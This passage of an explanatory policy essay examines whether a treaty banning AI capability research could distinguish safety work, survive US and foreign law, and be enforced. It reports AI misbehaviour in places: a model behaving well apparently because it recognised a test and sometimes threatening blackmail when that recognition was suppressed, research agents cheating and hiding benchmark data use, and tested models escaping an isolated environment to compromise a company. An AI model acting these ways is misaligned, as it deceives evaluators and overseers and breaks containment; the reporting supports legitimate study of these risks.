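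That distinction is harder to draw when one paper both explains a model and changes how to train it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, does both. It introduces the Jacobian lens, a way to list the words that a model's internal activity makes it more likely to produce, even if it never writes them.

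A transformer processes text in layers and holds a long list of numbers, h, for each token at every layer. The researchers measured how a small change in h at layer ℓ would alter the numbers in the final layer, both for that token and for later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts to get a matrix Jℓ. The lens then skips the remaining layers:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jℓh))

W is the matrix the model normally uses to convert its final layer into a score for each token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable tokens are the lens's description of what the model is processing.

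For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. This shows that the pattern helped produce the answer, whereas the lens reading alone could have been a coincidence.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes how the company used the lens to check its own models. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it both a motive and the means to blackmail an executive. It never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to recognizing a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behavior apparently depended in part on signs that the situation was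 staged, and an examiner who read only its answers would have missed this.

Gurnee and colleagues then turned their finding into a training method. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model also behaved better without interruptions, which they had not trained directly, and suppressing the new internal patterns removed most of the improvement. They call the method general-purpose, and a developer might try it on habits such as checking a calculation or considering a second solution. Nobody has shown that this would make a model more capable, but because it might, a researcher would be unsure whether the book's draft would restrict the method.

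### How closely safety tests follow capability

Officials might hope to use test scores to separate safety research from capability research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared safety and capability benchmarks to see how far they differ. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks to find the weighted combination that best accounted for the differences between models. This combination explained about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score.

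They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
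| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

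Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly tracked general capability. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They were especially critical of scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise AI that knows more than they do. They argued that many of its methods were repackaged ways to get AI to answer more questions correctly.

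The table shows that more capable models tend to score higher on some safety tests. It doesn't show that safety methods make models more capable, so it would be a mistake to read it as a list of research that a ban should cover. The results do suggest that a halt might stop models from gaining the truthfulness and moral knowledge that come with scale, though it might also stop the trends toward more sycophancy and more knowledge of weapons.

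The study also gives reason for caution about classifying research by its description. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would track capability, and even the choice of formula affected the result. On the same questions, one common measure of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another had a 20.1% correlation.

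The models in the study are now old, and later benchmarks have tried to separate the two qualities better. MASK, which Ren and other colleagues released in 2025, compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers without that pressure, so a model can be wrong without counting as dishonest. On MASK, larger models gave more accurate answers but were not more honest.

### Whether safety researchers should publish

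Safety researchers have argued for years about whether to keep their own results secret. In 2018, MIRI announced that it would withhold most of its new research by default. It worried that a better understanding of AI could speed up capabilities, and it wanted its staff to pursue ideas without first asking whether each would be safe to release. In 2020, MIRI reported that the research had made limited progress. Secrecy may have contributed by limiting outside criticism, but the problems were also very hard, so MIRI's results are weak evidence about the effects of secrecy.

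In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan thought the decision to publish interpretability research should depend on how much a result helped alignment compared with how easily others could use it to advance capabilities. They suggested that researchers publish low-risk work widely and show high-risk work to a few trusted people first. For example, a draft on induction heads might go to several laboratories before the public, so that someone could point out its use in designing new architectures.

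Article VIII ignores the safety benefits of research, which are half of that comparison. It would treat a result that greatly helped alignment and somewhat helped capabilities the same as one that helped only capabilities.

Publication practice in 2026 is mixed. Anthropic released code for the Jacobian lens and helped build a public demonstration on open models, but it withheld details of how AI speeds up the company's research. Among the policy proposals, pre-publication review is closer than Plan A's near-total openness to what Hobbhahn and Chan suggested, although under review officials would choose the readers.

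Before Anthropic released its paper on the Jacobian lens, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of the brain inspired the paper, questioned the company about a draft. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they write that the report was still changing during those weeks, partly because of their queries. Private review can therefore improve a paper. Publication also let people Anthropic had not chosen test the method, which secrecy would prevent. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, for example, reproduces a small example on an open model.

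### Alignment research done by AI

Stopping new models could slow alignment research even if nobody restricted its methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for better safety training. The study covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, four agents surveyed the published literature and five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

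An agent proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one H200 chip, and a separate program tested the model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

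The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which rewards improvement on every benchmark. A method that scored 90%, 90% and 10% on three benchmarks would get 43% overall, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. The agents could then read one another's results and try again.

The best methods also worked for all ten failures on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared them with 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after a test, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Two of the three researchers who ran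 the study are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the model behind the agents.

Each half-hour run used about 10^18 FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of the level that needs approval under the MIRI agreement, so the agreement's training limits would not affect this work. A ban on publishing advances in post-training might, because the agents began from published methods and later searches would have less to build on. The agents also needed a capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which would not exist if governments had stopped AI development in August 2025. A halt today would leave that model in use, though perhaps under the monitoring that Scher and colleagues expect for AI that can do research.

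They have a reason to worry about this kind of system. Chen and colleagues' code is public, and someone could replace the safety benchmarks with tests of mathematics or programming, so that the same agents would search for ways to make a model more capable. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores on three capability benchmarks, but they did not reject methods that raised those scores.

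### Whether caution is worth the delay

Scher and colleagues consider the objection that a short pause would be enough because AI could do the alignment research. They accept that this might work if companies were far more careful than they are now, but call it "an irresponsible gamble". They argue that early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The plan also requires AI that is either aligned or does useful work under control, and they doubt anyone could be confident of either.

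Chen and colleagues' results answer only part of this. They chose failures that existing benchmarks can measure, and they say that harder problems, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal, are more difficult to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on such problems could look convincing yet contain serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then build the next model wrongly believing they had made it safe. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including attempts to hide the use of benchmark data. It is not known how many errors a similar check would miss where no benchmark exists.

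A supporter of the halt could add that existing models leave researchers plenty to study. Researchers have only begun to understand these models, and they can already use the Jacobian lens to find hidden reasoning in models from 2025. But Scher and colleagues also expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in more advanced AI, where a failure could be irreversible. If they are right, researchers can't discover every problem they need to solve by studying existing models, and building more advanced ones would create the danger the halt is meant to prevent.

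Their case for caution is strongest if the halt lasts. They admit that it may not, and that leaders might one day have to choose between abandoning the agreement and letting a secret project overtake them. In that case, every year that the ban had slowed alignment research would count against the ban.

### A safety exemption

The simplest remedy would be to exempt research intended to make AI safer. Companies would then have a strong reason to label their work as safety research. Ren and colleagues found that this already happens without a ban, because the label can improve a company's image or help a researcher win a grant.

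Officials could instead require evidence that a method improves safety without improving capability. They could adapt the test that Chen and colleagues used and reject methods that clearly raised capability scores as well as those that lowered them. But learning from human feedback might have passed this test. OpenAI found in 2022 that the method made GPT-3 slightly worse on several standard language benchmarks, although people preferred the resulting model's answers.

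The MIRI agreement already has a "controlled" category that would fit many of the difficult cases. Officials could place dual-use safety work there instead of banning it, so that researchers could continue and publish it. They could also state in advance that evaluations, and interpretability work that only examines existing models, are unrestricted. Officials would still have to decide case by case on new training methods, such as the one from Gurnee and colleagues, and reviewers would have to consider the benefit to alignment, which the current text does not require.

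## Whether governments could lawfully forbid publication

If officials had to approve papers before publication, American courts would call each refusal a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before anyone publishes it. Courts presume that a prior restraint violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could enforce Article VIII of their agreement partly through existing rules on exports, arms and patents, and they cite the law on nuclear secrets as a precedent. Each of these covers some research, but none clearly lets officials stop an independent researcher from posting a better optimizer.

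### The test for a prior restraint

The leading case is *New York Times v. United States* (1971), in which the government tried to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers in a short unsigned opinion, which said only that the government had not met its heavy burden. Justice Potter Stewart explained in a separate opinion that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Only one other justice joined him, but many lawyers now use his words as the test, as does *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of restrictions on AI.

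Under Stewart's test, the government would have to show that publication would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Suppose a university researcher wants to post a paper on an optimizer that trains general models with 30% less compute, which equals about four months of algorithmic progress at the usual rate of 3x a year. The damage would not be direct, because a company would have to adopt the optimizer, train a dangerous model with it and then lose control of the model. It would probably not be immediate either, because these steps could take years. The government could argue more easily that the damage would be irreparable, since nobody can withdraw a published method and perhaps nobody could stop a superintelligence. But the test requires all three, and the word "surely" sets a high standard of proof.

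The government might reply with the drafters' argument that many such papers together would steadily erode a compute cap until it failed. That argument fits the test badly, because a judge would have only one paper to consider, and its author could say that the cap would fail whether or not her paper was published. The government would have a much stronger case against a paper that explained how to build superintelligence on a few gaming computers. Even then, it would have to prove that the method worked, and it's hard to see how it could do so without building the system.

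Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction. They wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet shown its destructive power as the atomic bomb had. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised the company Hugging Face. That incident would help the government show that advanced AI can be dangerous, but it would not connect the danger to any particular paper.

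### Born-secret rules

Most American classified information comes from the government and its contractors, whose staff agree to keep it secret. But the Atomic Energy Act restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, whoever creates it, until officials release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A physicist who worked out a weapon design without access to government files would hold restricted data.

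Mark and Scher think Congress could use this act as a model for classifying AI research. They conclude that Congress would have to pass a new statute, because no agency has the power today. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a question of major economic or political importance. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden cited in his 2023 order on AI, would be a weak substitute, since Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defense.

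Classifying research by statute would not by itself stop anyone from publishing it. The Vietnam history was already classified when the newspapers obtained it, and the government still needed a court order that satisfied the First Amendment to stop them. Mark and Scher therefore argue that an AI classification law must include provisions justifying the restraints needed to enforce it, but they do not draft these provisions. Congress might list a few specific methods and record the evidence against each, which would be easier for decentralized training than for everything that "significantly" improves a model.

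The closest precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A federal judge in Wisconsin ordered a magazine not to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, finding that the government had met Stewart's test. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order, and other courts are free to disagree with it. The case left open whether Congress can make privately created information secret from the moment it is created, and whether an author may publish a secret worked out from public sources. The judge's reasoning also depended on the well-known effects of the hydrogen bomb, and an AI regulator would have no comparable evidence.

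### Punishment after publication, and review before it

One way the United States might carry out Article VIII is to prosecute authors after they publish. A law that punishes speech for its content must usually pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than that interest requires.

This standard is hard for a government to meet, but easier than Stewart's test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, and did not require proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher use the case to defend limits on releasing dangerous models. It offers less support for punishing the optimizer's author, because the law in *Holder* covered people who worked with particular groups and left independent speech legal, whereas she would be publishing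 her own idea for everyone. Prosecution could also be counterproductive, because a public trial can reveal more secrets than the original leak.

Governments may require advance permission for some kinds of speech if officials have clear standards and decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government must justify a refusal. Article VIII has no deadline or appeal, so Congress would have to add both. Even with these safeguards, a court could reject a system that refused permission because of a paper's content.

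Congress would also have to let the agency change its rules quickly. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a major rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final version another 90. Together, these steps can take seven to eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it doubles in that time. The law already allows shortcuts for military matters, foreign affairs and emergencies, and Congress could exempt an AI agency from this process altogether.

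### Algorithms as speech

A government might try to avoid these tests by arguing that an optimizer is a tool, not speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged a similar argument when American rules required a license to export his encryption program. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. In 1999, a federal appeals panel agreed by two votes to one with respect to his source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules, and the court never issued a new decision.

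The Bernstein rulings are therefore persuasive but not binding. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges may consider what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. The government could use *Corley* to defend an order against posting an optimizer's code. But an optimizer fits into a few lines of algebra, and a paper that explains the algebra is much more clearly speech. If the paper could still be published, a competent programmer could soon rewrite the code from it.

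Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights, because people don't use weights to exchange ideas. The protection may be weaker for a company's algorithms than for a university's. A publication ban would therefore restrict the part of AI development with the strongest constitutional protection.

A ban on experiments would be easier to defend than a ban on publication, because a training run is mostly conduct rather than speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects scientific experiments. A mathematician who proves a theorem about optimizers without running anything would have a stronger claim to protection than an engineer whose research requires a computing cluster.

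### Patents and grants

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials forbid an inventor to publish a method described in a patent application, and in some cases to use it, if disclosure might harm national security. Officials have issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography, according to Scher and colleagues. An order normally lasts a year, though officials can renew it, and the inventor may claim compensation.

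The Act has no effect on someone who never applies for a patent. Machine learning academics usually post a preprint first, and an optimizer's formula may be too abstract to patent. American law also lets an inventor publish and then apply within a year, but by then a secrecy order would be useless. Secrecy orders might stop a company from disclosing a few methods in patents, but most frontier companies could keep those methods as trade secrets.

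Public funding gives officials more freedom, because the government may decide what research to pay for, but it has less power over what recipients publish. In 1991, a federal district court struck down a contract clause that would have let the National Institutes of Health stop Stanford University from publishing preliminary results on an artificial heart. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require groups that took money to fight AIDS to adopt its policy against prostitution as their own. A funding agency could therefore refuse to support work on optimizers, but it would have trouble controlling what a researcher published from work it had not funded.

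### Export controls

The Commerce Department can require a license to send certain technology abroad. Its regulations also treat sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. If officials added a new training method to the controlled list, an engineer at an AI company might need a license to explain it to a Chinese colleague in the same office.

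These controls generally do not cover published information or manuscripts submitted to journals for publication. They also exclude fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily share widely and for which the researchers have accepted no secrecy restrictions. The university's optimizer would qualify from the first experiment to the preprint, unless the university had accepted a grant that limited publication, but a company's secret optimizer would not qualify. Export controls can therefore reinforce a company's decision to keep its research secret, but they don't require academics to keep theirs secret. The Commerce Department could rewrite the exclusions, but a rule that required a license to publish would raise the same objection as the rule Bernstein challenged.

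In June 2026, Commerce used these powers on AI models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a letter of June 12 required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly separate its users by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that a second letter on June 26 lifted the Mythos license requirement for trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, and that Fable became available abroad again on July 1.

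The order shows how quickly Commerce can act against one company. Commerce sent the first letter without warning or a public rule, and the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that no review by other agencies had been necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). But the order may not have been lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who sends a prompt to a model never sees its weights or source code, so the company has not released any technology to them. A lawsuit filed on June 23 makes a similar argument. This argument would not help a researcher whose unpublished source code Commerce restricted, because the deemed-export rule covers sharing source code.

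The US government can also impose economic sanctions, but Congress has barred it from using them to control "informational materials". That exception would probably protect a published paper.

### Measures in force and before Congress

The Biden administration came closer to a general control on AI technology in January 2025, when it required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* notes that the rule exempted published weights and did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or other code. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

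An export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts sending advanced chips to data centers anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. The rule covers chips and related technology, not papers on training methods. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule's legal basis is uncertain because Congress has not passed a bill, which the Commerce Department had earlier supported, to give the department power over remote access. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that the public may comment until January 19, 2027.

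The most restrictive bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes penalties of up to 20 years in prison for violating the bans or trying to circumvent them. Summaries of the bill describe bans on developing and deploying systems, not on publishing research, although a prosecutor might argue that some papers help others get around the pause.

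Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. If it does not pass before that Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Another bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That power would not extend to a professor's preprint. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release.

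### What a treaty could change

A treaty cannot authorize Congress to violate the First Amendment. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a case about military trials of American civilians abroad, four Supreme Court justices wrote that no agreement with another country can free the government from the Constitution's limits, and courts have since accepted this. The Court applied a similar principle to speech in *Boos v. Barry* (1988), when it struck down a ban on signs criticizing a foreign government near its embassy, although officials cited a duty under international law to protect the dignity of foreign missions.

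A treaty could still improve the government's case. If the United States alone banned the optimizer paper, its author could argue that someone in China would publish the same method and the ban would achieve nothing. An agreement that bound nearly every country would weaken this argument, and would be evidence that rival governments considered the danger serious enough to give up an advantage. Judges would still ask whether this particular paper was dangerous.

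The United States could instead join with a reservation, a statement that it does not accept part of a treaty. It did this in 1992 when it joined a human rights treaty that requires countries to prohibit propaganda for war. A similar reservation to the publication ban in Article VIII would avoid a conflict with the Constitution, but other countries might refuse to ban papers that Americans could still publish.

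### The European Union and China

European judges would have more room to uphold a ban. Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research shall be free of constraint, and Article 11 protects expression. Article 52 allows limits on both rights if they are set out in law, leave the core of the right intact, and are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. A court could therefore uphold a restriction on the optimizer paper without finding that the harm was immediate. It would probably ask whether a milder measure, such as a compute cap that fell as algorithms improved, would work as well.

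Current EU law mostly exempts research. The AI Act does not apply to models developed solely for scientific research, and the EU's export rules exempt basic research and public information. Each member state is responsible for its own national security, so a ban on those grounds would probably need national laws as well. This might be especially difficult in Germany, because its constitution protects research without listing any grounds for limiting it. The government would have to justify a ban by another constitutional value, such as the right to life.

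China's constitution also mentions freedom of scientific research, but Chinese courts do not strike down unconstitutional laws. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers scientific and technological secrets whose disclosure could harm the country's security or interests. Officials do not have to show direct or immediate damage, and the secrecy authorities settle disputes over what is secret. The law does not classify AI research as a whole, and companies such as DeepSeek publish detailed reports. Since 2020, China has required a license to export certain algorithms that recommend content to users.

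Chinese officials could probably forbid publication of the optimizer paper without a new law. Under the MIRI agreement, China could enforce the publication ban almost immediately, while the United States would first have to pass a statute and then defend it in court, perhaps for years. The difference in timing would be smaller for a ban on large experiments, which American courts would be more likely to uphold.

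## Whether a ban could be detected and enforced

Open publication is easier to police than secret research because officials can read published work, while an experiment on a few chips may leave no trace outside the building.

### What hosts and employers could do

Volunteer moderators at arXiv, the field's main preprint server, check that a paper is original research on a suitable subject before it goes online, and they can decline it. arXiv, an independent nonprofit since July 2026, is a Delaware corporation, so Congress could order it to pass doubtful papers to government reviewers if the courts allowed that.

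arXiv already turns away some kinds of paper. The Decoder reports that it accepts review articles and position papers in computer science only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. Since October 1, 2026, each author may submit only two papers a month, because AI tools had removed the old practical limit on how many papers a person could write. According to The Insider (2026), arXiv received 40,363 manuscripts that September, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and submissions to its artificial intelligence section had grown more than sixfold. Gault (2026) reports that moderators were struggling to keep up.

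Government reviewers would face the same volume. If 1% of those manuscripts contained banned research, and screening software caught 90% of them but also flagged 5% of the lawful papers, it would flag about 2,400 papers a month, roughly 2,000 of them lawful. At one working day per flagged paper, about 120 reviewers could review them all, but the software would still miss about 40 banned papers a month. An international agency could afford this, but the reviews would delay the lawful papers that were flagged.

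Officials would need to stop a paper before it was published. arXiv treats posted papers as a permanent record and offers its collection for bulk download, so other people would have copies of any paper it later removed.

Conferences could help enforce a ban because they have power over researchers' careers. NeurIPS already punishes authors and reviewers who collude by rejecting all their papers, informing their employers and sharing their names with related conferences, and it could punish researchers who submit banned work in the same way. But by the time it rejected a paper, the preprint would often be online and several reviewers would have read the method.

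Researchers may also resist a ban. In March 2026, NeurIPS published a handbook that linked its submission rules to an American sanctions tool that was much broader than the law required. The China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers and providing academic services, according to Caixin Global (2026). China's national science association accused the organizers of politicizing research, Tang reports in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026). NeurIPS (2026) apologized, blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, and returned to the sanctions it was legally required to follow.

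Those sanctions still apply even though the main 2026 meeting is in Sydney, because the foundation that runs NeurIPS is under American jurisdiction. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) describes calls for the foundation to leave the United States. The episode suggests that organizers will obey a law they dislike, but researchers may go elsewhere if they think one country is imposing the rules. The MIRI agreement would partly address that concern, since China would help run it.

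Code hosts can also remove material when a government objects. In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that hides the source of cryptocurrency payments, and GitHub took down its code. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, soon posted a copy, and GitHub restored the original after the Treasury clarified that people could lawfully share the code. If sharing had stayed illegal, GitHub could have removed Green's copy too, but not the copies on other people's computers.

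Universities could require approval before a project starts, as they do for experiments on people, and dismiss staff who went ahead without it. Grant-makers could stop funding the research. These measures would work well on anyone who needs a salary, a grant or a degree.

### When the host is outside the agreement

A member state could punish its own residents for posting a banned paper on a foreign server, because the MIRI agreement makes each state responsible for what people in its territory do. The state could do little about an author who lived abroad. Governments could block the website, but blocking has a poor record. Sci-Hub, which offers pirated scientific papers, has stayed online through years of lawsuits and court orders. The formula for an optimizer such as Muon is short enough to fit in a forum post, so its author could publish it without a preprint server or code host.

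The coalition would therefore have to pressure the country. Scher and colleagues propose giving members access to AI chips and imposing sanctions and visa bans on states that refuse to cooperate. They expect the United States and China to bring in nearly all other countries. But a server in any country that stayed out could make a banned method available worldwide within a day, even if that country had no AI chips and so posed little threat to a compute cap.

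The ban would still remove most of the reasons to publish. An author who posted a method anonymously would get no job, grant or reputation from it, and readers would have less reason to trust it.

Public papers can also help inspectors. Scher expects some people who break a research ban to publish their findings out of conviction. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, already searches scientific literature for clues. Scher thinks AI inspectors could do the same. A successful publication ban would deprive them of some of this evidence unless hosts sent inspectors the papers they rejected.

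### How many people inspectors would have to follow

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the contributors listed for six models, including 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, and got 2,708, then rounded up because some companies, such as Anthropic and xAI, don't publish enough detail to count. They also estimate that the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds, citing David Luan, who was head of Amazon's AGI laboratory. Luan said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with "a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a frontier model.

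All of these figures are rough. Companies credit contributors differently and have hired more people since those reports. The drafters' count of about 70,000 people at the top AI conferences includes students and recruiters but misses researchers who don't attend. In his 2026 paper, Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the researchers who matter to frontier AI.

There are few enough people to interview regularly. If two inspectors spent one day a year on each person, interviewing 5,000 people would take about 45 full-time inspectors, and interviewing 70,000 would take about 640. Getting truthful answers would be harder than paying for the interviews.

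### Articles IX and X of the MIRI agreement

Article IX makes each state responsible for deterring banned research at home. Governments may not trust one another to do this, so the Research Controls division would add international checks. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work in related areas. The division could monitor where these people work. It could also place American and Chinese auditors in former AI laboratories and in organizations whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research.

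Article IX of the draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would go further by monitoring researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their jobs. The treaty's own agency would conduct the interviews instead of the two superpowers. Both drafts suggest that deliberately trying to develop ASI at humanity's expense could be treated as a crime against humanity.

An inspector could ask researchers what they have worked on since the ban, who paid for it, and where their former colleagues have gone. If several well-known specialists left their jobs for an employer nobody could identify, that would be a reason to investigate. *The Closing Window* argues that a government would find it hard to recruit top researchers secretly because there are so few of them.

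Article X would require states to protect people who report violations in good faith, offer them and their families asylum or similar protection, and refuse to enforce nondisclosure agreements that would silence them. A country would also have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection, so the United States or China could veto one on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not let a country refuse an inspection in this way, though Scher notes that no country has yet used its procedure for short-notice inspections.

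### Scher's 28 mechanisms

In his paper on verification, Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with expert security and hidden data centers. A known company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might do forbidden research even though it generally obeys the law. Rogue academics might continue the research out of conviction, but they would probably progress slowly with few resources unless they found a new paradigm.

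He lists 28 mechanisms against them. Five, such as educating researchers about the rules, would encourage compliance or prevent violations without checking for them.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants | Someone must know or suspect something |
| Declared high-risk organizations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, signed statements by staff | Misses organizations that authorities don't know about |
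| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of how people use AI models | Misses chips that authorities haven't located |
| Spread of dangerous AI and methods | 3 | Preventing AI that can do AI research, protecting company secrets | Delays a secret project without revealing it |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the most effective at finding secret projects. He suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agency would need another source of money, because a secret government project would be unlikely to pay a fine.

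Large projects are more exposed to whistleblowers than small ones. If each of n members has an independent probability p of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each member of a secret research team independently has a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 10% for a team of five, 64% for a team of fifty and 98% for a team of two hundred. In practice, members don't decide independently, because a government can choose loyal people and threaten their families. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons program after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. Western governments suspected the program existed but learned little about its size until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

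Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring, payments for chip rentals and communications about restricted work. Scher expects AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programs, because only chips and data centers leave much of a physical trace and research needs relatively few chips. Searches become more useful once inspectors have a suspect, because researchers usually record their ideas and results in notes, code and experiment logs. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve such searches.

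For known companies, Scher prefers automated checks. Software could screen a company's code and experiment records, and check whether anyone is asking AI models to do forbidden research. Inspectors would have to confirm that the software checked everything and that nobody could fool it.

An AI agency could supplement the software by stationing auditors in laboratories, just as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Companies could also have five or more employees from different divisions sign a statement that no restricted research is under way. The signed statements would cost little, but Scher thinks they would fail against a highly competent violator.

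He also values checks for unapproved training methods on monitored chips, which might keep a secret project from using the largest clusters.

Governments could quickly start using whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work, but some ways of monitoring chips need years of research. Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban. He considers unknown data centers the most difficult problem. Many useful experiments need no more than about eight H100 chips, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, though he did not study that question in detail.

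### What the deterrence estimate rests on

Scher guesses that criminalization would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its former level. He bases this on general reasons why people and companies obey criminal laws. He did not survey researchers or compare the ban with earlier ones.

He cites a 2013 review of deterrence by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, who found stronger evidence that people respond to the chance of getting caught than to the severity of the punishment. Long prison sentences would therefore deter researchers less than the guess might suggest if they thought they wouldn't be caught. The guess seems most plausible for large companies, which have known offices, many employees and investors to answer to. It is least plausible for a secret government project, whose staff would have their own state's money and protection.

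### When AI systems do the research

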